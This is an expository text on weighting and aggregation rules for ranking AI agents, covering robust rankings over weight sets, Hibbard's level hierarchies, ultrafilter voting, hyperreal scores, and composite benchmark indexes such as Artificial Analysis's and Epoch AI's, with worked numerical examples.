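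### Rankings that hold for a whole set of weights

An evaluator may be sure that goal 1 matters at least as much as goal 3 without knowing how much more. She can consider every set of weights with w₁ ≥ w₃, and rank one agent at or above another only if it scores at least as high under all of them. A's score minus C's is 0.8w₁ − 0.8w₃, which is never negative when w₁ ≥ w₃, so A ranks at or above C.

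A lead is a weighted sum, so its lowest value always occurs at a corner of the admitted set. This set has three corners, so she only has to check three choices of weights.

| Weights on goals 1, 2, 3 | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

B beats C under every admitted set of weights, although the evaluator has no opinion about goal 2. A and B stay unranked because each scores higher than the other at some corner. Reporting a range of scores for each agent would hide the fact that C never scores higher than A under the same weights. A, with performances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, scores between 0.5 and 0.9 under the admitted weights, and C, with 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, scores between 0.1 and 0.55, so their ranges overlap.

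To rank A and B, she has to shrink the set of allowed weights, and how she shrinks it depends on how important she thinks each goal is. If goal 1 counts at least as much as goal 2 and at least twice as much as goal 3, A always scores at least as high as B. Without the factor of two, the set includes equal weights, under which B scores higher. An evaluator who instead starts from w₃ ≥ w₁ will rank C at or above A.

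*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on visibility in AI-generated answers, warns that analysts must justify the range of weights they allow before they look at the results, because otherwise it "provides another way to select a favorable ranking". The paper also distinguishes two reasons for allowing several sets of weights. They may represent different legitimate priorities, or they may be the frequencies that fit the available data. More data can narrow the range only in the second case.

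Neither kind of set accounts for errors in measuring performance. If every performance in the example could be off by 0.05 in either direction, A could score as much as 0.1 below C with all the weight on goal 2, so the evaluator could no longer rank A at or above C.

#### How much of a real ranking survives

*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate online stores, combines business results, reliability and continuity with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its sensitivity check also tries weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and business results alone. The top four models and the last one rank the same under all three weightings. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads GPT-5.6 Sol 0.552 to 0.538 under the default weights, but trails 0.608 to 0.619 when reliability counts more. Because the scores are weighted sums, any order that holds under all three weightings also holds under every average of them. It may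 not hold for someone who cares mostly about continuity, because none of the weightings gives continuity more than 0.1.

*DSAEval* (2026) covers the possible weights more evenly. It ranks 13 data science agents under all 66 ways of dividing the weight among reasoning, code and final result in steps of 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first in 60 of them, and MiMo-V2-Pro comes first in the six that favour code most. An evaluator with a reason to exclude those six can rank Claude Sonnet 4.5 first without choosing among the remaining weights.

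#### Counting the weightings an agent wins

Another rule is to rank agents by the share of weightings under which they come first, such as 60 out of 66. This requires a distribution over weightings. *BenchScope* (2026) draws 10,000 random weightings of six language model benchmarks. If all weightings are equally likely, the leader changes in 38% of draws, and 23 different models come first at least once. The leader changes in only 12% of draws if they cluster around equal weights, and in 63% if they favour extreme weights. *BenchScope* also finds that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights.

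Ranking agents by how often they come first can give a different result from ranking them by average score, even when everyone accepts the distribution of weightings. If all weightings of the three goals in the opening example are equally likely, C comes first in 35.6% of them, B in 32.3% and A in 32.1%, but B has the highest average score, 0.60 against 0.53 for A and C. An agent's average score over these weightings equals its score under equal weights, so ranking by the average brings back all the problems of equal weights, including the question of how to count goals.

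### Scoring by the hardest level an agent passes

*Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011) sorts environments into levels and scores an agent by the highest level it can pass, instead of using a weighted sum. This is meant to give more credit for difficult environments and to allow agents time to learn.

The test is a guessing game in which the agent and an opposing machine, called an evader, each produce a 0 or a 1 in every round. The agent wins a round if the bits match. The agent passes against an evader if, from some round onwards, it predicts every bit correctly, however many mistakes it made before.

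In the finite version, level m contains every evader with at most m states. An agent's score is the largest m for which it passes against every evader at that level. Hibbard proves that some agent passes any given level by describing one:

1. List every machine with at most m states and simulate all of them.
2. Predict whatever the first machine on the list would do next.
3. When the evader's actual bit appears, delete every machine that got it wrong.

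If the evader has at most m states, the agent never deletes the machine that matches it. The list is finite, so the deletions eventually stop, and from then on the first machine on the list is always right.

No finite agent passes every level, because an evader can contain a copy of the agent and always produce the opposite bit. For an agent with 1,000 states, this evader needs at most 2,000 states, since it tracks only the agent's state and the evader's own last bit. The agent's score is therefore below 2,000. Hibbard accepts that computing resources are an important part of intelligence on this measure. To separate agents that reach the same level, he adds the number of rounds an agent needs before it stops making mistakes at that level.

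#### Who orders the levels

The finite version orders evaders by their number of states, but a different order can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent F passes against every evader with up to 50 states, but fails against one that repeats a 1 followed by about a million 0s. Agent G passes against that evader but fails against one that repeats an irregular pattern of 40 bits. By number of states, F scores at least 50 and G scores less than 40. But a short program can produce the million-bit pattern, while the program for the irregular pattern has to list all 40 bits. If levels depend on program length, F can fail at a lower level than G and rank below it.

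Hibbard also defines a version for machines with unlimited memory, in which the levels depend on computing time. He uses a list of functions that set how many steps an evader may use before its nth bit. Each function on the list raises the limit or leaves it unchanged. He suggests starting with the constants from 1 to 100, followed by n, 2n, 3n and so on. An agent that passes against all evaders limited to 5n steps, but not 6n, then scores 105. With 1,000 constants instead of 100, the same agent would score 1,005.

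Hibbard later reconsidered this choice. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) distinguish the idea of judging agents by the growth rate of their defeated opponents' computing times from the 2011 method of measuring that growth. They call the method "somewhat arbitrary" and survey several others.

Requiring an agent to pass against every evader at a level also implies a strong judgement about importance. An agent that fails against a single two-state evader can score at most 1, even if it passes against every other evader with up to a million states. Hibbard wanted to give difficult environments more credit than Legg and Hutter do, but on his measure success at difficult levels cannot make up for one failure at an easy level. He suggests letting agents pass with a fixed share of correct predictions, between half and all. That would tolerate occasional errors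 against an evader, but the agent would still have to pass against every evader, and someone would have to choose the share.

### Letting environments vote

In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander compares two agents by treating environments as voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large. Under his rule, unlike in a weighted sum, rescaling a goal's rewards doesn't change the goal's influence.

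Counting the votes by majority, the obvious method, can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose three household robots place as follows.

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | X | Y | Z |
| Cooking | Y | Z | X |
| Vacuuming | Z | X | Y |

If robot X beats robot Y on two of three tasks, Y beats robot Z on two, and Z beats X on two, then no ranking can place every robot above the one it beats on most tasks.

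#### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a fault of majority voting. Suppose there are at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, and we want a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a single consistent ranking, whatever those rankings are. We might ask for two further properties:

- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, the final ranking does too.
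- The final order of two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two.

By Arrow's theorem, the only rules that satisfy all this are dictatorships, where the final ranking always follows the preferences of one particular voter. In Alexander's setting, the dictator would be a single environment. He shows why that would be a poor measure, at least if the environment involves no chance. For any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes and repeats the actions the first agent takes in that environment. Both agents collect the same reward, so they would count as equally intelligent.

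Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because the sum uses the sizes of the leads, which rankings leave out. The theorem also covers every possible combination of rankings, and real results may not include the ones that cause the problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) checks results on the 57 subjects of a language model benchmark for three structural conditions that help to avoid the problem, and finds that at least one holds for all subjects in 46.5% of evaluation settings.

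#### Which sets of environments win

Alexander takes another way out, which is to have infinitely many voters. Kirman and Sondermann proved in 1972 that non-dictatorial rules then exist, and that each rule with the two properties corresponds to an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a collection of winning sets. Agent A counts as more intelligent than agent B if the set of environments where A earns more is one of the winning sets. The collection has to follow four rules:

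1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
3. If two sets win, the environments they have in common also form a winning set.
4. For any set of environments, either that set wins or the set of all the others does.

Together, these rules determine how any two agents, A and B, compare. The environments divide into those where A earns more, those where B earns more and those where they tie, and exactly one of these three sets wins. Rule 3 prevents cycles in the ranking. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C wherever the two sets overlap. That overlap is also a winning set, so A ranks above C.

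Majorities don't satisfy rule 3. Among three environments, the first and second form a majority, and so do the second and third, but the two majorities share only the second environment, which is not a majority.

With a finite number of environments, the rules always produce a dictator. Suppose no environment wins on its own. Then by rule 4, for each environment, the set of all the others wins. Rule 3, applied repeatedly, implies that the overlap of all these sets wins. But the overlap is empty, which contradicts rule 1. So some environment wins on its own, and by rule 2 every set that contains it wins too.

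This argument fails for an infinite list because rule 3 combines two sets at a time. Applying it finitely many times removes only finitely many environments, so infinitely many remain in the overlap and no contradiction arises. Mathematicians call an ultrafilter without a dictator "free".

#### Why nobody can write one down

A free ultrafilter specifies, for every set of environments, whether that set outweighs all the others. For example, either the even-numbered environments outweigh the odd-numbered ones or the reverse. If the even-numbered ones do, then either those divisible by four outweigh all other environments, or the remaining even-numbered ones do. These choices must be consistent with each other, and they must cover even sets that follow no describable pattern. Every proof that a free ultrafilter exists is non-constructive, meaning that it doesn't produce an example, and logicians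 have proved that nobody can give a concrete one.

Deciding which sets of environments win is a judgement about which environments matter. In the earlier example, agent P scores 1 in every even-numbered environment and 0 in every odd-numbered one, while agent Q scores 0.4 everywhere. P ranks as more intelligent if the even-numbered environments win, and Q does otherwise. Some free ultrafilters give each result, so the choice of ultrafilter determines which agent ranks higher.

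Alexander calls the combination of a list of environments and an ultrafilter an "electorate", and expects different electorates to measure different kinds of intelligence. For example, the environments in one electorate could all be chess games against different programs. He regards the ultrafilter as a convenient parameter that absorbs many arbitrary choices, such as how much to discount later rewards or how much risk to accept. That keeps the definition short. But although an evaluator can explain why she gave cooking a weight of 0.8, she can't justify an ultrafilter's infinitely many verdicts, because nobody can list them.

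#### What finite results are worth

Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning set, so an agent could fail in the first billion environments without affecting its rank. In Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, a finite number of environments determines almost the entire score. A practical test always uses a finite number, so we can't infer anything about the ultrafilter ranking from its results unless we assume that the tested environments resemble a winning set of the others.

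Agents can also tie when one is plainly better. Suppose agent S earns the full reward in environments whose first observation is an even number and nothing elsewhere, while agent T does the reverse. A team that acts as S after an even first observation and as T after an odd one earns the full reward everywhere. Alexander proves that such a team always ties with one of its members. If the even-number environments decide the ranking, S ties with the team despite earning nothing in the other environments, which may also be infinite in number.

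Alexander offers his comparisons because he can prove general statements about them, not for practical use. For example, he can prove that replacing both members of a team like this one with more intelligent agents makes the team more intelligent. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar comparison for the same reason, after attempts to prove its results for Legg and Hutter's measure failed.

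### Scores finer than real numbers

In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen (2024) keep the weighted sum but question whether real numbers are fine-grained enough to express it. In their example environment, the Garden of Eden, the agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and −1 the first time it takes a certain forbidden action. All other rewards are 0, so the total is 1 for an agent that never takes the forbidden action and 0 for any other.

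One agent has a 1% chance of taking the forbidden action at every step, and another has a 99% chance. After 100 steps, the first agent has about a 37% chance of still having its reward, and the second has a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance. But over an endless interaction, both chances fall to zero, so both agents have an expected total reward of exactly 0.

#### From one environment to the whole score

Alexander and Pedersen then choose a reference machine on which the Garden of Eden determines these agents' universal intelligence. They start from a symmetric machine, where any agent that ignores rewards scores 0 because its results in each environment and its sign-flipped dual cancel out. They change the machine for one pair only, so that the Garden of Eden has a one-bit program and its dual a two-bit program. These have weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so an agent that ignores rewards now scores

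(1/2 − 1/4) × V = V/4

where V is its performance in the Garden of Eden. Both agents have a V of 0, so both score 0.

Yet the 1% agent is better in a clear sense. Suppose the same random numbers between 0 and 1 drive both agents, and each agent takes the forbidden action whenever the number is below its threshold of 0.01 or 0.99. The 1% agent then keeps its reward whenever the 99% agent does, and sometimes when the 99% agent loses its reward. The 1% agent is therefore the better choice for anyone who needs an agent for a finite number of steps, even though the two scores are equal.

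#### A score for every step

The proposed remedy is to stop reducing a whole interaction to its limit. For each number of steps n, Alexander and Pedersen calculate the weighted sum of the rewards an agent expects to have collected by then. The two agents' results are

0.99ⁿ/4 and 0.01ⁿ/4.

The whole sequence of results becomes the agent's score. To compare two sequences, they again use a free ultrafilter, this time with numbers of steps as the voters. One score is larger than another if its sequence is larger for a winning set of these numbers. These scores are hyperreal numbers, which include the real numbers and also infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The 1% agent is ahead after the first step and every later one, so it gets the larger score, although both scores are infinitesimal.

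For this to work, an agent's expected running total has to stay between −1 and 1 at every step in every environment, which is stricter than capping the final total. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the hyperreal score then differs from the ordinary one by at most an infinitesimal. The hyperreal scores can therefore break ties, but they keep the order of any two agents whose ordinary scores differ, even if bad weights produced that order.

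The evaluator must therefore still choose and defend a reference machine, and now also needs an ultrafilter. The choice of ultrafilter can determine which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent J takes the forbidden action with probability 50% at step 1, 75% at later odd-numbered steps, and 0% at even-numbered steps. Agent K takes it with probability 75% at even-numbered steps and 0% at odd-numbered steps. The table shows each agent's chance of still having its reward.

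| Steps taken | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| K | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

J and K swap the lead at every step forever, and both chances approach zero. K ranks higher if the ultrafilter favours odd numbers of steps, and J ranks higher if it favours even numbers. Choosing an ultrafilter that favours even numbers is a strange judgement about when performance matters, but it is still a judgement.

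#### Simpler remedies

A discount that shrinks each later reward by a fixed factor would also separate the 1% agent from the 99% agent, because an agent would score higher the longer it kept the reward. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge this, but point out that Legg and Hutter had good reasons for rejecting such discounts. An evaluator could also fix the number of steps in advance. With 100 steps, the two agents would score about 0.09 and almost exactly 0, and she could report both as ordinary numbers.

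Alexander and Pedersen admit that the reference machine in the example is contrived. They conjecture that similar ties exist on familiar machines, but they haven't been able to produce one because the infinite sum is hard to calculate. They answer the objection that nobody can compute a hyperreal score by saying that nobody can compute universal intelligence either. They add that finite-length simulations would show the 1% agent ahead, as the hyperreal ranking does.

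### What a ranking loses without the weighted sum

An evaluator who admits more than one weighting gives up a complete ranking. If she admits every weighting with w₁ ≥ w₃, she can't use her ranking to decide whether to buy A or B. She can toss a coin or choose by price, but if she falls back on a default weighting, it determines her choice and needs the justification she had hoped to avoid.

Hibbard's levels rank every pair of agents, allowing ties, but a difference between levels has no usable size. The step from level 10 to level 11 need not equal the step from 11 to 12, so a buyer can't work out how much extra to pay for either. Votes don't give her the size of a lead either, but a weighted sum does, provided that its weights mean something to her. B's lead of 0.60 to 0.53 under equal weights is the same as a gain of 0.2 on one of the three goals. Hyperreal scores keep these ordinary differences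 and add infinitesimal ones, which no price above zero could reflect.

The weighted sum also makes mixtures of agents easy to score. Alexander and colleagues proved that a mixture's score is the weighted average of its members' scores. This holds under every set of weights an evaluator admits, and also for hyperreal scores, because the theorem covers the expected reward after any number of steps as well as the final total.

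The level of a mixture of two agents isn't always the average of their levels. Hibbard's agents don't act at random, but his definition extends naturally to agents that do if we require an agent to pass a level with certainty. An even mixture of an agent at level 10 and one at level 20 then scores 10 rather than 15, because half the time it acts as the weaker agent, which fails at level 11.

The environments' votes on individual agents don't determine where a mixture of those agents would rank. Suppose A earns 1, B earns 0.4 and C earns 0 in every environment. An even mixture of A and C earns 0.5, so it beats B everywhere. If B earned 0.6 instead, every environment would still rank A first, B second and C third, but B would beat the mixture.

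## Weights in composite scores for current AI systems

A buyer comparing language models usually wants a complete ranking, and the publisher of one must decide how much each test counts. One current score weights ten abilities equally, another uses weights that its publisher revises every few months, and a third uses a statistical model to determine each test's influence from the results.

### Ten abilities with equal shares

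*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on human ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the total score.

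| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability and better on seven, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights do affect how far GPT-5 seems to be from 100%. Merging storage and retrieval into one ability and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise its score to 61%. Weighting the 47 narrower skills in the paper's tables equally would lower it to 54%, partly because the paper lists ten kinds of speed. Both changes are small, but weighting storage at 28% and each of the other nine abilities at 8% would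 lower the score to 46%.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights are also easy to understand, and anyone can recalculate the score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that, because psychologists drew up the list of abilities for people, a developer can't drop the ones a system lacks without openly revising the definition. The paper adds that the weights are a separate choice, made for AI, and that evaluators need to disclose it.

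*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights treat very different failures alike. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from those two abilities, and so does one that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. Reynolds argues that a system that can't retain anything between sessions lacks something essential to general intelligence, whereas a slow one may not.

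Changing the weights only partly solves this problem. If storage had 28% of the weight, a system that was perfect at everything else and remembered nothing would still score 72%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% on their own total and still have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile of ten abilities alongside the total. Their project's website lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so these figures don't describe the strongest systems of 2026.

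### When strength in one ability can't offset failure in another

An arithmetic mean lets an agent make up for a weakness with a strength elsewhere. A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, makes this much harder. Suppose agent P scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another, while agent Q scores 0.45 on both. P has the higher arithmetic mean (0.5 against 0.45) but the lower geometric mean (0.3 against 0.45).

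| Rule | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 |

P leads only under the arithmetic mean, although both abilities have equal weight throughout.

The appropriate rule depends on how tasks use the abilities. If the abilities are cooking and laundry, and a household needs each equally often, P succeeds at half the jobs, which is its arithmetic mean. If the abilities are seeing a shirt and gripping it, folding requires both. If the two steps succeed independently, P folds 9% of shirts and Q about 20%. The geometric mean ranks P and Q correctly here because it is the square root of that success rate.

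Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence is more like folding the shirt. In people, for example, limited working memory can hold back reasoning. He scores systems with a family of averages called power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n abilities. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean replaces it there. Lower values of p penalise weak abilities more heavily. Since no value of p is clearly right, Fourati averages the result over all values from −1 to 1.

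| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the table of abilities.

#### Choices inside the stricter average

A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny floor, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. This is why GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 rather than zero, but the result depends heavily on the size of the floor. For GPT-5's ten published scores, a floor of a thousandth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 31, a millionth gives 15 and a billionth gives 8. Scores in whole percentage points are too coarse to determine which floor is right.

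The average also depends on the range of p. A rough calculation from the five values in GPT-5's row reproduces the average of 24, but averaging only from p = 0 to p = 1 would give about 44.

Fourati cites outside tests as support. GPT-5 got about 10% or 18%, depending on the version, on the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to its composite score of 24 than to 58. GPT-4 got about 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to its composite score of 7. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests may not be comparable, and a harder or easier test would have matched a different average.

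With a geometric mean, each ability's effective weight depends on the agent's scores and is largest for the ability the agent is worst at. For agent P, a small gain on the weak ability raises the composite score nine times as much as an equal gain on the strong one, while for agent Q the two gains count equally.

An advantage of the geometric mean over a weighted sum is that rescaling one test doesn't change the ranking. Multiplying everyone's results on that test by ten multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor. But adding a constant to everyone's results, which is harmless in a weighted sum, can reverse the order. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tests, and another scores 0.5 on both. The first agent leads by 0.52 to 0.50. If the second test is multiple choice and the evaluator subtracts the 0.25 that guessing would earn, the first agent trails by 0.21 to 0.35.

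How an evaluator divides up abilities also matters. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's reasoning score from its five parts using a geometric mean. The score falls from 70% to 19% with the published weights for those parts, and to 5% with equal weights.

### Weights that change with each version

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, chooses both the tests and the weights for its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these for version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026:

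| Category | Tests and their share of the total |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work, 25% | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding, 25% | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science, 25% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General, 25% | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Equally weighted categories still give skills unequal weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science are in different categories, but both require a model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, so terminal work gets 25% of the total. Artificial Analysis also sets weights within a single test. On AA-Omniscience, correct answers count for 10% of the index and avoiding false answers counts for 5%.

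The scale used for AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week office projects, is in effect another choice of weight. Its results are Elo ratings, which are calculated by comparing submissions in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. An extra 200 rating points therefore add 0.1 to the test score and 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that gain, as would raising the test's weight from 15% to 30%.

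Artificial Analysis limits trade-offs within some tests. For example, a model scores zero on an AutomationBench-AA task if it breaks a rule stated in the task, however many of the task's objectives it completes. But the overall index is a weighted average of the tests, so a model can still offset low scores in science with high scores in office work.

The weights of the categories changed three times in 2026:

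| Version | Agents, later knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1, June | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3, September | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0, October | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In June, Artificial Analysis wanted to emphasise tasks in which models act as agents. It said the September changes were meant to bring the index closer to real problems, use more private tests that developers can't prepare for, and replace tests that the best models had nearly mastered. These are good reasons to change tests, since a test that every model passes no longer separates them and a leaked test rewards memorisation. But these reasons don't explain why general abilities should count for 18% in June, 30% in September and 25% in October.

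#### A change of order in June 2026

The revision to version 4.1 changed the order of models with openly available weights (the numbers that define a trained model). MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the scores from 7 June, lists MiniMax M3 at 54.7, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 53.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 on 16 June, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 level at 44, followed by Kimi K2.6 at 43 and then MiMo. DeepSeek had drawn level with MiniMax, which previously led it by 3.2 points, and passed MiMo, which had led it by 2.3.

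This could have happened without any model improving or declining, but the new weights may not be the cause. Artificial Analysis also replaced or upgraded several tests and removed another at the same time. The third-party copy may also have used a different setting of DeepSeek's model.

Recalculating a composite score with different weights but the same test results can show the effect of the weights alone. Raschka, who publishes profiles of language models, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores under version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The next table shows the composite scores under three sets of category weights for Mistral Large 4 and for a hypothetical model that scores 27 in every category.

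| Category weights from version | Mistral Large 4 | Invented rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26.05 | 27.00 |
| 4.1 | 27.17 | 27.00 |
| 4.3 | 28.07 | 27.00 |

The rival wins under the current weights and loses under both older sets. Raschka warns that averages of these category scores can differ slightly from the official total, but here the average is close to the official figure of 26.0. A lead of about a point can therefore depend on the weights, though this example doesn't show how often real models change places for this reason, as two did in StoreBench.

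#### Weights for particular professions

Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that its index suits every purpose. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate scores for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. The company weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks, using a classification of work activities. In the finance and accounting index, for example, carrying out multi-step office tasks gets 30% and business knowledge gets 25%.

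Weights based on how often accountants do each task are easier to defend, because a critic can check them against records of accountants' work. But they don't reflect how important each task is, and a rare task can be important, as putting out a kitchen fire is.

### Letting the results determine each test's influence

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, has no list of weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it, which resembles the way psychologists analyse exam questions. They assume that a model's score s on a benchmark, or standard test, follows an S-shaped curve:

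s = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 88%.

A computer chooses the values of C, D and α that minimize the sum of squared errors between the curves and the actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can work with missing scores, a major practical advantage over a plain average, which would be unfair to models tested on harder benchmarks. Old and new models can share a scale even if they have no benchmarks in common, provided that other models link them through shared benchmarks.

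Only differences in capability affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit size is arbitrary too. The paper sets both by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI updates the index continuously and counts 41 benchmarks in its undated overview.

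#### What replaces the importance weight

A benchmark influences a model's capability estimate most where its curve is steep. If the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties are already known, the steepness at the model's level is

w = α × s × (1 − s)

where s is the predicted score. When a model beats the prediction on one benchmark by a small amount e, its capability estimate rises by about w × e, divided by the sum of w² over all the benchmarks it took. This follows from minimising the squared errors, leaving aside a small penalty that Ho and colleagues add to keep the estimates stable.

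Suppose a model with a capability of 2 has taken three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Slope α | Difficulty D | Predicted score | w | Rise in capability for a score 10 points above prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep, at the model's level | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Shallow, at the model's level | 1 | 2 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Steep, far too easy | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The third row shows only the rate because a model can't score 10 points above 98%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the surprise in the first row equals three or four months of progress.

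A benchmark's influence therefore depends on the model being scored. Grade-school arithmetic problems, for example, help to place a weak model but hardly affect a strong model's score. Epoch AI describes this as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal.

The slope measures how closely results on a benchmark follow the capability that the other benchmarks also reflect, not how important the benchmark is. A test of something vital but unrelated to that capability, such as dealing with a kitchen fire, would probably get a shallow slope and have little influence on the score. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their field. It judges importance earlier, when it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet mastered. Ho and colleagues add that users could give more weight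 to the benchmarks they consider relevant.

#### Prediction as a justification

The main argument for this method is that its scores predict other results. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model is likely to fail at it. Ho and colleagues related their capability scores to the logarithm of these times, using about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit the relation and the rest to check it. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

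This is a better defence than most weights have, because the figure could have turned out low. The figure supports using the index to predict performance on METR's software tasks. Someone who wants to predict how well models teach children would need a different check, and might find that other weights predict this better.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. A buyer who needs to analyse photographs could therefore choose the wrong model by relying on a small difference in the general index. Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

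### Redundant tests and Nash averaging

Fitting the curves doesn't stop a goal from gaining weight when it is split in two. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily dividing a benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions are the same. They suggest working with individual questions instead, but developers often publish only total scores.

David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy, called Nash averaging, in their 2018 paper *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. They treat evaluation as a game between two players. One chooses an agent to get a high score, and the other chooses a test to keep the score low. Each player can choose at random, with fixed probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The test player's equilibrium probabilities become the weights.

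Suppose three models have these scores.

| Test | Model L | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Writing | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

L does well if the test player chooses coding too often, and M does well if it chooses writing too often. The test player can hold the other player's score down to 0.55, but no lower, by putting a weight of 5/12 on coding and 7/12 on writing. Adding a copy of either test doesn't help the test player, so a test and its copies share the weight the test had alone.

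| Averaging method | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of both tests | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain average with coding included twice | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Plain average with writing included twice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Nash averaging in all three cases | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

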